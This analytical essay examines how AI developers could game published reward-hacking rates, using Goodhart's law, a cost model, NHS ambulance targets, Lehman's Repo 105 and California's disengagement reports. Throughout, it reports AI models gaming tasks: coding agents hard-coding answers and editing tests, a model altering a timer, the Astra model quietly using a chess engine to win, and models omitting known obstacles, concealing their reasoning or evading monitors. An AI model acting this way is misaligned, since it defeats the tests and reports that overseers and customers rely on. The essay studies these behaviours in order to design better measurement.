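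Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can separate it from the goal, three of which need no opponent. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for error. If a developer measures twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest rate of reward hacking, that version's low rate is probably due partly to luck. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. For example, a detector that worked on crude cheats might fail on a model whose only remaining cheats are subtle. In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher simply raises everyone's grades.

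The adversarial variant involves another party with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a (possibly invented) story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the incentive as

G′ = G + M,

where G is what the other party wanted to begin with, M is the regulator's measure, and G′ is what that party wants once the regulator has attached a reward to the measure. The party then looks for some other cause of M, one that the regulator overlooked or took to be fixed, and changes that. For a rate of reward hacking, the overlooked cause is the developer's way of counting.

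### How a firm differs from a model

A model that hard-codes test answers also exploits a measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its proxy, and judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this. Coding agents now edit test scripts. A rule about reward hacking therefore creates a second-order Goodhart problem, because Goodhart's law applies to the firm that reports how often its model games measures, as well as to the model.

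A firm has more ways to game a measure than a model does. Training can make a cheat more common whether or not the model understands that anyone objects to it, but a firm's staff can work out what a rule is for and deliberately get around it. They can also ask lawyers whether a convenient reading is permissible, which can help them practise creative compliance (keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose). Firms can influence the rules themselves by lobbying over statutes, writing their own frameworks and helping to draft technical standards, whereas a coding agent's tests are usually already written. California's bill was narrowed in response to opposition, which shows that this influence can matter.

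A firm is also easier to deter. It has customers to lose, employees who may report it, and email that a court can read.

But a firm can game the measure without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a team can choose among three defensible definitions, which give rates of 3%, 8% and 20%. If its members look at the results before choosing, and each finds the definition that gives 3% a little more sensible than the others, the firm will publish 3% and everyone involved may believe it is the right figure.

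### Four premises

The argument that firms will game a reported rate of reward hacking can be set out as four premises:

1. A low reported rate is worth money or legal safety to the firm.
2. The firm controls some of the choices behind the rate.
3. Changing those choices costs less than changing the model.
4. Outsiders rarely detect the change.

If all four hold, a purely self-interested firm will game the measure at least somewhat. The evidence for some of the four is much stronger than for others.

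A low rate of reward hacking currently has little legal value to a developer, since no known law limits reward hacking. That value would grow if a legislature set a limit. The commercial value is probably larger. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers, and that its monitoring of agents is a key part of how it reassures regulators, legislators and the public.

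Concern for reputation can change how organisations behave even when their income is not at stake. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues with a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Publicly ranked hospitals made significantly more effort to improve than those that got their results privately or not at all. Managers of the publicly ranked hospitals did not expect them to lose market share, and they didn't, but the managers worried about their hospitals' reputations. AI developers now appear in similar public rankings, such as CheatBench's.

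**Control over the choices.** This is the best supported of the premises. Counting heuristic programs as reward hacking multiplied Claude Code's rate on EvilGenie by eleven, and a developer that tests its own model decides whether to count them. But a developer can't choose the definition that an outside benchmark uses, and a statute or regulator could set one definition for everybody.

A developer can switch from the wide count to the strict one with a small edit to a document. To lower the true rate, the developer has to find out why the model cheats, train it differently, and check that the new training hasn't damaged anything else. It seems safe to assume that this usually costs more, but no developer has published figures showing how much more.

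Real reductions can also be large. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Covert actions overlap with reward hacking but are not the same thing, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Still, a developer facing a limit of 5% might be able to meet it by retraining.

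Gaming the measure also has drawbacks for the firm. Engineers need an accurate figure to do their work, so a firm that publishes a flattering one may have to keep both, and the unpublished figure becomes evidence if anyone investigates.

**The chance of detection.** Nobody can count undetected gaming, so this premise is hard to test directly. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, and firms can test each other's. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the findings. But such tests show how a model behaves under the outsider's definition and tasks, not how the developer arrived at its own number. Gray Swan's rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is less than half of CheatBench's, and that gap is not evidence of misconduct by either evaluator. A developer that reported an even lower rate could also attribute it to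 differences in definition and tasks. To establish that the developer had tried several definitions and chosen a favorable one, an outsider would need the definitions it rejected or an employee willing to talk. That may take years. Volkswagen used its emissions software for years before outside researchers exposed it.

### An illustrative cost model

A small model shows how much gaming these premises imply. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

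Suppose that a model's true rate of reward hacking is 20% and the law requires the reported rate to be no more than 5%. The developer has to remove 15 percentage points. It can do this by real reduction, a, which changes the model, or by gaming, g, which changes only the count, so

a + g = 15.

Let the cost to the developer be

(4a² + g²)/2.

The squares mean that each further point costs more than the one before. This is plausible for both activities, because a developer will start with the cheats that are easiest to fix and the readings of the definition that are easiest to defend. The 4 makes real reduction four times as expensive as the same amount of gaming.

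At the margin, real reduction costs 4a per point and gaming costs g per point. If one were cheaper, the developer could save money by shifting toward it, so the two are equal at the cheapest combination. Putting 4a = g into a + g = 15 gives a = 3 and g = 12. The developer reports 5%, but its true rate is 17%. This costs it 90 units, compared with 450 if all 15 points came from real reduction and 112.5 if they all came from gaming.

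A regulator that suspected gaming might tighten the limit to 2%. The developer would then have to remove 18 points, and the same reasoning gives a = 3.6 and g = 14.4. The true rate would fall only from 17% to 16.4%, while the reported rate would fall by three points, leaving the reported rate further from the true rate than before.

Now suppose that the limit stays at 5% but each gamed point carries an expected penalty φ, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The next point of gaming then costs g + φ. Setting 4a equal to this, with g = 15 − a, gives

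a = (15 + φ)/5.

A penalty of only 3 units per gamed point lowers the true rate to 16.4%, the same as tightening the limit did. Gaming stops when the penalty φ reaches 60, because the last honest point costs 60 units. If the developer has a one in twenty chance of being caught, the fine would have to be 1,200 units per gamed point to stop gaming, more than the 450 units that complete honesty would cost in total.

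| Rule | Real reduction (points) | Gaming (points) | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit, no penalty for gaming | 3 | 12 | 17% | 5% |
| 2% limit, no penalty for gaming | 3.6 | 14.4 | 16.4% | 2% |
| 5% limit, expected penalty of 10 per gamed point | 5 | 10 | 15% | 5% |
| 5% limit, expected penalty of 60 per gamed point | 15 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that gaming is cheaper than real reduction. If gaming cost four times as much as real reduction, the developer would choose a = 12 and g = 3, and the true rate would be 8%.

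The model is simple and related to the multitask theory that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, about how people respond when their rewards depend on only part of their job. A typical example is a teacher whose pay depends on exam results, which leave out much of what a school is for. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, summarise the result as a dilemma for whoever sets the targets, because neither a few good indicators nor a larger number of poor ones will avoid significant distortion. In the cost model, the regulator sees only the sum of a and g. It can press for a higher sum, but the developer decides how to divide the extra effort and puts four fifths of it into gaming.

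This model of the firm's choice leaves out several factors that could change its conclusion. The developer may not know its true rate. It could ignore the limit and pay the fine, or keep the AI model off the market. Gaming may have a large drawback however little of it a firm does, such as the risk that a whole team objects, so a firm might do none even though the first point looks easy to game. Training an AI model against a detector may also teach it to avoid the detector, in which case part of what the firm sincerely counts as real reduction is the AI model gaming the detector.

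Most published models of AI regulation don't cover gaming. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also use squared costs, but for two companies in sequence, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety standard for the second company alone can make the final product less safe, because the first company can cut its own spending and leave the second to reach the standard. Appropriate standards for both can improve safety and leave both companies better off. In their model the regulator sees the true level of safety, so a company can't comply only on paper.

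### English ambulances and the eight-minute target

Some of the best evidence on how organisations respond to this kind of pressure comes from the National Health Service in England. From 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation, or "trust", an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on a few key targets and a wider set of indicators. It published the ratings, and managers whose trusts did badly risked losing their jobs.

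Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, emergencies that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, and Bevan and Hood report that some trusts reached only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70% in 2002–03. According to Bevan and Hamblin, three trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05.

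Bevan and Hood found that the share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening (category A) ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Of 1,000 emergency calls, one trust might have had to reach 75 people within eight minutes and another 375, and both would have reported 75%. This variation resembles the choice between a strict and a wide definition of reward hacking. It does not prove gaming, because control rooms may have sincerely disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues put calls in category A only if an ambulance could arrive in time, or reclassified them afterwards, but Bevan and Hamblin note that inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

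Inspectors also found signs that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. If a trust records its times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it. To check this, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and compared that with the number on record.

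Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectors' estimate that even the most dramatic corrections to response times improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. A good part of the improvement was therefore probably real. The comparison with Wales and Scotland supports this. They adopted the same target without public rankings, and in the middle of the decade their services were still reaching fewer than 60% of such calls within eight minutes. But the 6% covers only altered times, not selective classification or the alleged practice of moving ambulances from rural areas into towns, where they could reach more people in time.

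Work without targets fared worse, as multitask theory would predict. English trusts had no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and their performance on those calls hardly changed. Bevan and Hood describe a more serious case, in which a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

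Being caught did not always stop the gaming. Inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet a later audit found that its control room had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust came forward, an audit found inaccurate response times at 6 of the 31 trusts. Some trusts had also changed the urgency of calls after the job was done.

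Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7% and 33% in the studies they reviewed. This significant minority is probably an underestimate, since nobody audited the figures systematically and evidence often surfaced by chance. They suggest that the government may have preferred not to look, because it wanted good results as much as the trusts did. A regulator that has set a limit on reward hacking could be in the same position, as could an auditor paid by the developer. Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads. Managers who volunteer their failures, and those who report honestly without drawing attention to them, may start gaming if they see colleagues prosper by it.

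The parallel with AI developers is imperfect. An ambulance trust's figures came from its own control room, and nobody could time a journey again afterwards, whereas an outside evaluator can rerun tests on a released model. But arrival within eight minutes is a much clearer concept than reward hacking, and a third of trusts still appear to have altered their records of it.

### Reasons to expect less gaming

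Many kinds of reward hacking annoy paying customers. A company that buys a coding agent wants programs that work, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce hard-coding even without regulation. OpenAI has described training GPT-5 to be less inclined to "deceive, cheat, or hack problems", although no law required it.

The cost model can include this. If each point of real reduction brings in b units from happier customers, the developer chooses a = (15 + b)/5. This is the formula for the penalty with b in place of φ, so the extra revenue has the same effect as a fine for gaming. When b is 60, the developer does no gaming.

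The size of b depends on the cheat. Customers will probably notice a program that fails on the first real input. They are less likely to mind an agent that finds the right answer in a file instead of working it out, and may never learn of it. Developers also sell models partly on test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the models' results on many benchmarks. There is no sign that cheating inflated those scores, but a cheat that raised an advertised score would have some commercial value, so b could be negative for some kinds of reward hacking.

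Developers also publish results that make them look bad. For example, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. It also reported regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both statements in his newsletter, thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. Omitting known obstacles is close to the kind of false success report that often accompanies reward hacking, so OpenAI had good reason to expect criticism for it.

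Similarly, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning, as Bensinger reported. OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company's head of safety training said the model had followed instructions poorly and had not been honest with testers about what it had done. A firm that cared only about its reported numbers could have looked for an easier test instead of cancelling the release.

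These disclosures are good evidence against the view that developers will hide whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about how developers would behave under a legal limit, because none of the published results put a company over one. "More likely to omit known obstacles" compares a model with an earlier one, and a developer risks little by being frank about that when no threshold depends on the answer. Similarly, the English trusts were under much less pressure to falsify their response times before the star ratings were introduced than afterward. The public also sees only the bad results that a company chose to publish or somebody leaked.

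Finally, a measure that firms game can still do some good. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish cases that people often group together under Goodhart's law. They treat a measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error, and ask what happens to G as someone selects for higher values of M. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the "weak" case, it stays below a ceiling short of its maximum. In the "benign" case, the measure gradually stops being useful for telling good results from very good ones, but the goal keeps improving. This happens, for example, if the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more. If they are also independent, and the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point on the measure corresponds to about 0.8 of a point on the goal when the measure is already very high.

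Majka and El-Mhamdi did not consider anyone who manipulates the measure on purpose, so their results don't directly apply to firms. But the ambulance figures suggest the same conclusion, since response times seem to have improved despite a good deal of cheating. In the cost model, the limit also lowers the true rate from 20% to 17%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on who believes the reported 5%. Suppose a customer receives 1,000 programs, knows that about 200 are hacked, and checks them all well enough to catch nine in ten of the hacked ones. About 20 hacked programs get through. If the model later hacks only 170 of 1,000, but the customer sees a reported rate of 5% and stops checking, all 170 get through.

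## Narrowing the definition

A firm can lower its reported rate of reward hacking with little effort by changing the definition. This is also easy to defend, because the firm doesn't have to falsify anything and can often truthfully say it has broken no rule. The best evidence of how firms do this comes from tax and accounting law, where companies have worked around definitions for decades.

### Creative compliance

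Tax evaders invent expenses or hide cash, while people who practise creative compliance pay lawyers to rearrange their affairs so that they can claim the tax doesn't apply. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) explains that both escape the law's intended effect, but creative compliers can call what they do "perfectly legal". *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* cites a 1991 article by McBarnet and Christopher Whelan on how hard the boundary between the two can be to find.

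Precise rules encourage creative compliance because a firm can see exactly what it has to change. British employers pay national insurance contributions on wages. Some financial firms avoided them by paying part of their staff's salaries in shares, which were exempt and easy to sell. The government then extended the contributions to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

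According to McBarnet, firms search a law for gaps, express exemptions and rigid definitions. A rule on reward hacking would probably contain all three. SB 53's exception for certain evaluations is an express exemption.

British accounting offers a closer parallel, because a definition determined a published figure. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. Many companies in the 1980s set up "orphan subsidiaries" that met neither condition. A owned half of B's shares and A's bank owned the other half. Each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A could then win every vote and use B for risky ventures without including B's debts in its own accounts.

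A 1981 conviction had made this easier to justify. A court convicted directors for including another company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it, although they argued that they already controlled it in substance. The Department of Trade then stated that companies had to keep strictly to the legal definitions, so companies with orphan subsidiaries could argue that the law required them to leave these out of their group accounts.

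A claim of legality is useful to a firm even if it is wrong, and many such claims succeed because nobody contests them. A firm that loses in court usually still avoids the penalties and disgrace of fraud, which is why McBarnet has described creative compliance as "fraud insurance". McBarnet's later article on the collapsed energy company Enron, *After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?* (2006), suggests that even the prosecutions in that case may have missed an opportunity to challenge creative compliance directly. An AI developer accused of understating its reward hacking rate could likewise produce its definition and a lawyer's opinion, and the dispute would then be about what the term means.

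McBarnet's evidence comes largely from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, so it is better at showing how creative compliance works than how common it is, though she calls it pervasive among large companies. She also argues that imprecise law is only half of the cause, and that the other half is the attitude that law is material to work on. AI developers may or may not share that attitude.

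### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The best-documented example comes from Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. A court-appointed examiner had access to the bank's emails, internal policies and former staff. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) devotes a volume to a device that Lehman called Repo 105.

From mid-2007, investors wanted investment banks to reduce their leverage, roughly the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital. Lehman could have sold property investments, but the low prices on offer would have meant large losses and cast doubt on the value of the investments it kept.

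In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank exchanges securities for cash and agrees to buy them back on a set date for the same amount plus interest. This is a short-term loan and the bank records it as one, so the securities stay on its balance sheet and its duty to repay the cash appears as a debt.

The American accounting standard SFAS 140 allowed a bank to record a transfer as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. It had to meet three conditions:

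1. The securities were beyond the reach of the bank and its creditors, even in bankruptcy.
2. The recipient was free to pledge or exchange them.
3. The bank did not keep effective control, for example through an agreement that both entitled and obliged it to buy them back before they matured.

Lehman designed Repo 105 around these conditions. To show that the securities were out of its creditors' reach, it wanted a legal opinion that the transfer was a true sale. It found no American law firm that would give that opinion under American law, so it got one from the London firm Linklaters under English law. Lehman's American companies then passed their securities to its London subsidiary, which carried out the transactions.

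Lehman used extra collateral to argue that it had given up control of the securities. It handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, when about $102 was typical for an ordinary repo of government-type securities. The reasoning seems to have been that $100 would not buy $105 of replacement securities, so Lehman could no longer be sure of getting the equivalent back. In practice, the deal was still a loan. Lehman had to buy the securities back, usually after seven to ten days, paid interest on the cash, and kept receiving the income from the securities.

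As a simplified example, suppose a bank has $1,000 of assets, $950 of debts and $50 of its own capital, so its leverage is 20. If it raises $100 through an ordinary repo and uses the money to repay other debts, its assets, debts and leverage are unchanged. If it uses Repo 105 instead, it replaces $105 of securities on its balance sheet with $100 of cash and a $5 claim under the buy-back contract. After using the cash to repay debts, it reports $900 of assets, $850 of debts and leverage of 18. A few days into the next quarter, it borrows $100 and buys the securities back, and its leverage returns to 20.

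Lehman did this on a very large scale at the end of each quarter:

| End of quarter | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repo 105 lowered Lehman's published net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9, and working papers by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, described a change of 0.1 as material. Repo 105 hardly affected the trend, however. Published net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and would have fallen by 3.9 without it. A developer that kept to one narrow definition of reward hacking could similarly publish a fairly accurate trend while misleading readers about how much reward hacking occurs.

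Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities and largely the same lenders. Valukas concluded that it had an accounting purpose and no business purpose. Emails support his conclusion. When one manager asked in May 2008 whether the European fixed-income business would meet its balance sheet target, a colleague replied that it was very close and that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". Lehman's global financial controller said he had warned two successive finance chiefs that the transactions lacked substance and could damage the firm's reputation if they became known.

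Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met SFAS 140, because he thought the answer made no difference to whether Lehman had misled investors. Lehman said in its accounts that it treated repos as loans, never disclosed Repo 105, and promoted its falling leverage to analysts. Valukas found enough evidence for claims against some of Lehman's officers and its auditor to go forward, but he did not find them liable.

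A developer that openly counts only hard-coded answers is therefore in a much better position than one that publishes the same number as its "rate of reward hacking" and lets readers assume it covers more. But excluded reward hacks may be harder to trace than Lehman's repo loans. The examiner's accountants could add back the cash value of each loan two years later, whereas a developer may keep no list of the runs its definition left out.

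### California's disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars are the closest regulatory precedent, because they required companies to count an automated system's failures but let them decide which events were failures.

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In its report for 2016, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, stated that its cars went in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. It quoted the DMV's explanation that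 the definition was meant to spare companies from reporting every routine case. This was sensible, since a driver who takes over to park at the depot has not revealed a fault.

The difficulty is the word "required". Test drivers take over when they are worried, and the company decides afterwards whether they needed to. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, Google's first report included 69 occasions when drivers took over for safety reasons, but the driver prevented the car from touching something in only 13 of them. A company that took "required" to mean that there would otherwise have been a collision could have reported only those 13.

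The definition had a large effect on the published rates. Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles in 2016, or one every 5,128 miles. That count excluded many thousands of routine disengagements. If the total had been 5,000, counting them all would have given one every 127 miles. The published rate is accurate under the definition, but readers who take a disengagement to mean any human takeover will badly misread it.

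The rates also improved quickly. Google's went from one disengagement per 785 miles to one per 5,318 within the period of its first report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*. The cars probably got much better, but easier routes or a stricter view of when a driver needed to step in would also have improved the figure, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

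Comparisons between companies had the same problem. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that nine companies recorded 2,578 disengagements in 2016. Waymo drove over 95% of the miles and had under 5% of the disengagements. It may have had far better cars, a different standard for what to report, or both.

There is no evidence here that Waymo misclassified anything. Google stressed in its first report that it was not trying to minimise disengagements, because engineers learned from them. But a year later, Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presented the new disengagement report as an indication of progress, so the company now had a reason to want a low number.

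The reports also excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The California DMV stressed in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Excluding deployed cars mattered more as the industry grew. All companies with testing permits together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, while Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

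In April 2026, California abolished disengagement reports because, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting, and the DMV adopted a narrower measure that commenters had proposed. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, but not when the takeover is precautionary. The *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The rule's legal definition was narrower, so this description makes the rule look less useful than it was on paper.

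The new rules are wider in other ways. Companies must report crashes, miles driven, system failures and cars stuck in traffic lanes, for both deployed and test cars. For test cars, they must also report hard braking on faster roads. Companies have very little room to interpret this term, because the rules define it as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

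### Six ways to narrow "reward hacking"

There are at least six ways to narrow a definition of reward hacking. The clauses quoted here are invented examples, and each has an honest use.

A definition can cover only certain acts, such as "altering, deleting or bypassing a test." This is easy to check automatically, but it excludes an agent that hard-codes the expected answers and leaves the tests alone. On EvilGenie's sound problems, this definition would cut the reward hacking rates of Codex and Claude Code to zero, because all of their cases were hard-coding. Only Gemini, which edited one test script, would still be counted. EvilGenie's main count also narrows the definition, though less, by leaving out heuristic programs.

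Another clause might require proof of the model's knowledge: "Reward hacking requires evidence that the model knew its designers would object." Law often separates mistakes from deceit, and engineers may need to fix them differently. But the clause would exclude an agent that hard-codes its answers without comment, because the evidence usually has to come from the model's written reasoning. The developer's training affects that reasoning. If training discourages a model from writing about cheating, the evidence could disappear while the cheating continues. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning, so the concern is not only theoretical.

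A developer could also count only violations of explicit rules: "Reward hacking means using a method that the instructions expressly forbid." This definition is fair to a model that had no way of knowing what was off limits, but it also excludes cases where a model copies its answer from a file that nobody thought to mention. CheatBench doesn't forbid using the answers it plants, so this definition would cut Claude Fable 5.1's reward hacking rate on the benchmark's knowledge-work tasks to zero. It would also give developers a reason to write fewer prohibitions into their tests.

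A developer could also seek to limit the definition by setting, as in "Reward hacking means such conduct while the model is working for a customer." This has some logic, since customers are the people a rule most needs to protect. But it excludes everything that happens in training and in the developer's own use, including the case of the model that altered a timer to fake a faster program. Those are also the settings where the developer can see most of what the model does. California's disengagement reports had the opposite limit, covering tests but not commercial service.

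A severity clause limits the definition to harmful cases, as in "Reward hacking counts only if it causes material loss." It resembles SB 53's requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator with a small staff may well want to see the worst cases first. However, the clause excludes a hard-coded program that a customer's engineer catches before installing it, even though the model behaved exactly as it would have if nobody had checked. The reported rate of reward hacking therefore depends partly on how careful customers are.

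Finally, a developer can relabel reward hacks as task defects with a clause such as "The count excludes runs affected by a defect in the task or its software." This would exclude a run in which an agent finds an incorrect test and hard-codes the wrong answer to pass it. Excluding broken tasks is normal practice, but nearly every reward hack depends on some defect, such as an answer file the agent can read or a grader that checks too little, so a developer that reads the clause broadly could exclude almost all of them.

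These clauses can be combined. Suppose a model's true rate is 20%, and each clause removes only 30% of the cases that the others have left. One clause brings the reported rate down to 14%. Four bring it to

20% × 0.7⁴ ≈ 4.8%,

which is under the 5% limit in the cost model, and all six bring it to about 2.4%. Real clauses would overlap in less regular ways, but the example shows why it is not enough to ask whether each exclusion is reasonable by itself.

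A developer can also do what Lehman did and change the behaviour just enough to escape the definition. If the rule covers only tampering with tests, the developer might train its model not to touch test files but do nothing about other kinds of reward hacking. The model might then hard-code its answers, and the reported rate of reward hacking would fall even though users were no better off.

### What the chess experiments show

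Clauses about knowledge and explicit rules are the hardest to judge, because there are good reasons to excuse a model that misunderstood its instructions. An informal experiment with GPT-6 Astra shows how such clauses work in practice. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the experiment, which closely repeated chess tests that Dean Valentine had run on the same model and published there.

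The instructions said that the test was of "your ability to play chess" and aimed to measure Astra's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Astra played one game as White by typing in moves, and only a win scored. The instructions mentioned that a chess programming library was available. They did not mention Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that the model could also access, or forbid its use.

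Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed this in its final output.

Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what one can work out through one's own knowledge and reasoning. In five games with this file, Astra read the definition, never used the engine, and lost every time. To find a shorter wording, Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, none of which expressly forbade the engine, and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the instructions reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. Each of three short definition files that mentioned reasoning reduced it to none in 10, while one that read "Your own knowledge" left it at 3 in 10.

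Hoang thinks Astra most likely misunderstood the original task. Its developer trained it to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted the available tools as part of its ability. When the wording ruled that out, Astra mostly played honestly and lost, although it could still have used the engine to win. This is evidence against Astra being willing to break any rule to win. Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one, but accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

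The behaviour also looks a lot like cheating. Someone who secretly copied every move from an engine in a chess test would struggle to convince the examiner that the engine was part of their ability. Astra didn't mention the engine, which fits this reading, but it may have seen nothing worth mentioning. The effect of the new wording doesn't prove that Astra had misunderstood the old one, because a model that knew what the examiner wanted but used any freedom the wording allowed would have behaved in the same way.

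Brendan Long objected in a reply to the post that Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, while someone using an AI system for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend, and not something they forgot to forbid. In his view, a system that needs extremely precise wording is dangerous regardless of why it needs it.

The two narrow clauses give strange results here. The knowledge clause makes the rate in the original 20 games either 0% or 100%, depending on which explanation one accepts, and the experiment can't settle which is right. A developer reporting on its own model could choose the innocent explanation in good faith. The explicit-rule clause gives 0% for those games. It also gives 0% for the ten "own reasoning" games, including the one where Astra used the engine anyway, because their instructions never expressly forbade it. NIST's definition counts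 all 20 original games as cheating because the evaluators wanted to measure chess skill and the engine made the results invalid.

The samples are small. With 1 case in 10, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from 20 in 20, but it may well explain the difference between "knowledge" and "reasoning". Hoang tested only Astra, at a single reasoning setting, and neither the post nor the reply has been peer reviewed. The results are better evidence that wording matters in this one test than of how often Astra cheats in general.

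Even so, the experiment gives developers a good reason to encourage clear instructions, because changing one phrase apparently changed the model's behavior and not just how someone counted it. Customers benefit only if they word their instructions the same way. A developer that tested Astra only with the careful wording might report a rate of 10%, while customers who wrote "your ability" could see one close to 100%.

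### Telling precision from narrowing

Every usable definition of reward hacking excludes something, and a broad definition can mislead as much as a narrow one if it counts honest mistakes. Four features of a change in definition help show whether a developer was trying to measure reward hacking more accurately or to report less of it.

Timing is usually the easiest to check. A definition that a developer fixes before seeing any results can't have been chosen for the number it gives. One that appears just after a bad result, or just before a legal deadline, deserves more suspicion. But late changes can be honest, because people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they apply it. For example, Gemini removed a time limit, so EvilGenie's reviewers had to decide whether that was reward hacking.

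A developer should also give a reason for excluding hacks and apply it consistently. Suppose a model hacks in 50 of 1,000 runs, and 900 of those runs are trivial tasks that account for 45 of the hacks. The developer excludes hacks on trivial tasks because it considers them unimportant. If it still divides the remaining 5 hacks by all 1,000 runs, it reports a rate of 0.5%. If it also excludes the 900 trivial runs, it divides by 100 and reports 5%. The developer could give the same reason for either calculation, but only the second applies it to both the hacks and the runs.

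Publishing the excluded cases is probably the best sign of good faith, because readers can then add them back to the count. Gabor and colleagues allowed this by reporting heuristic programs separately. A developer that changes its definition can publish both the old and new rates for at least one model. This takes little extra work, since the developer has already counted the cases.

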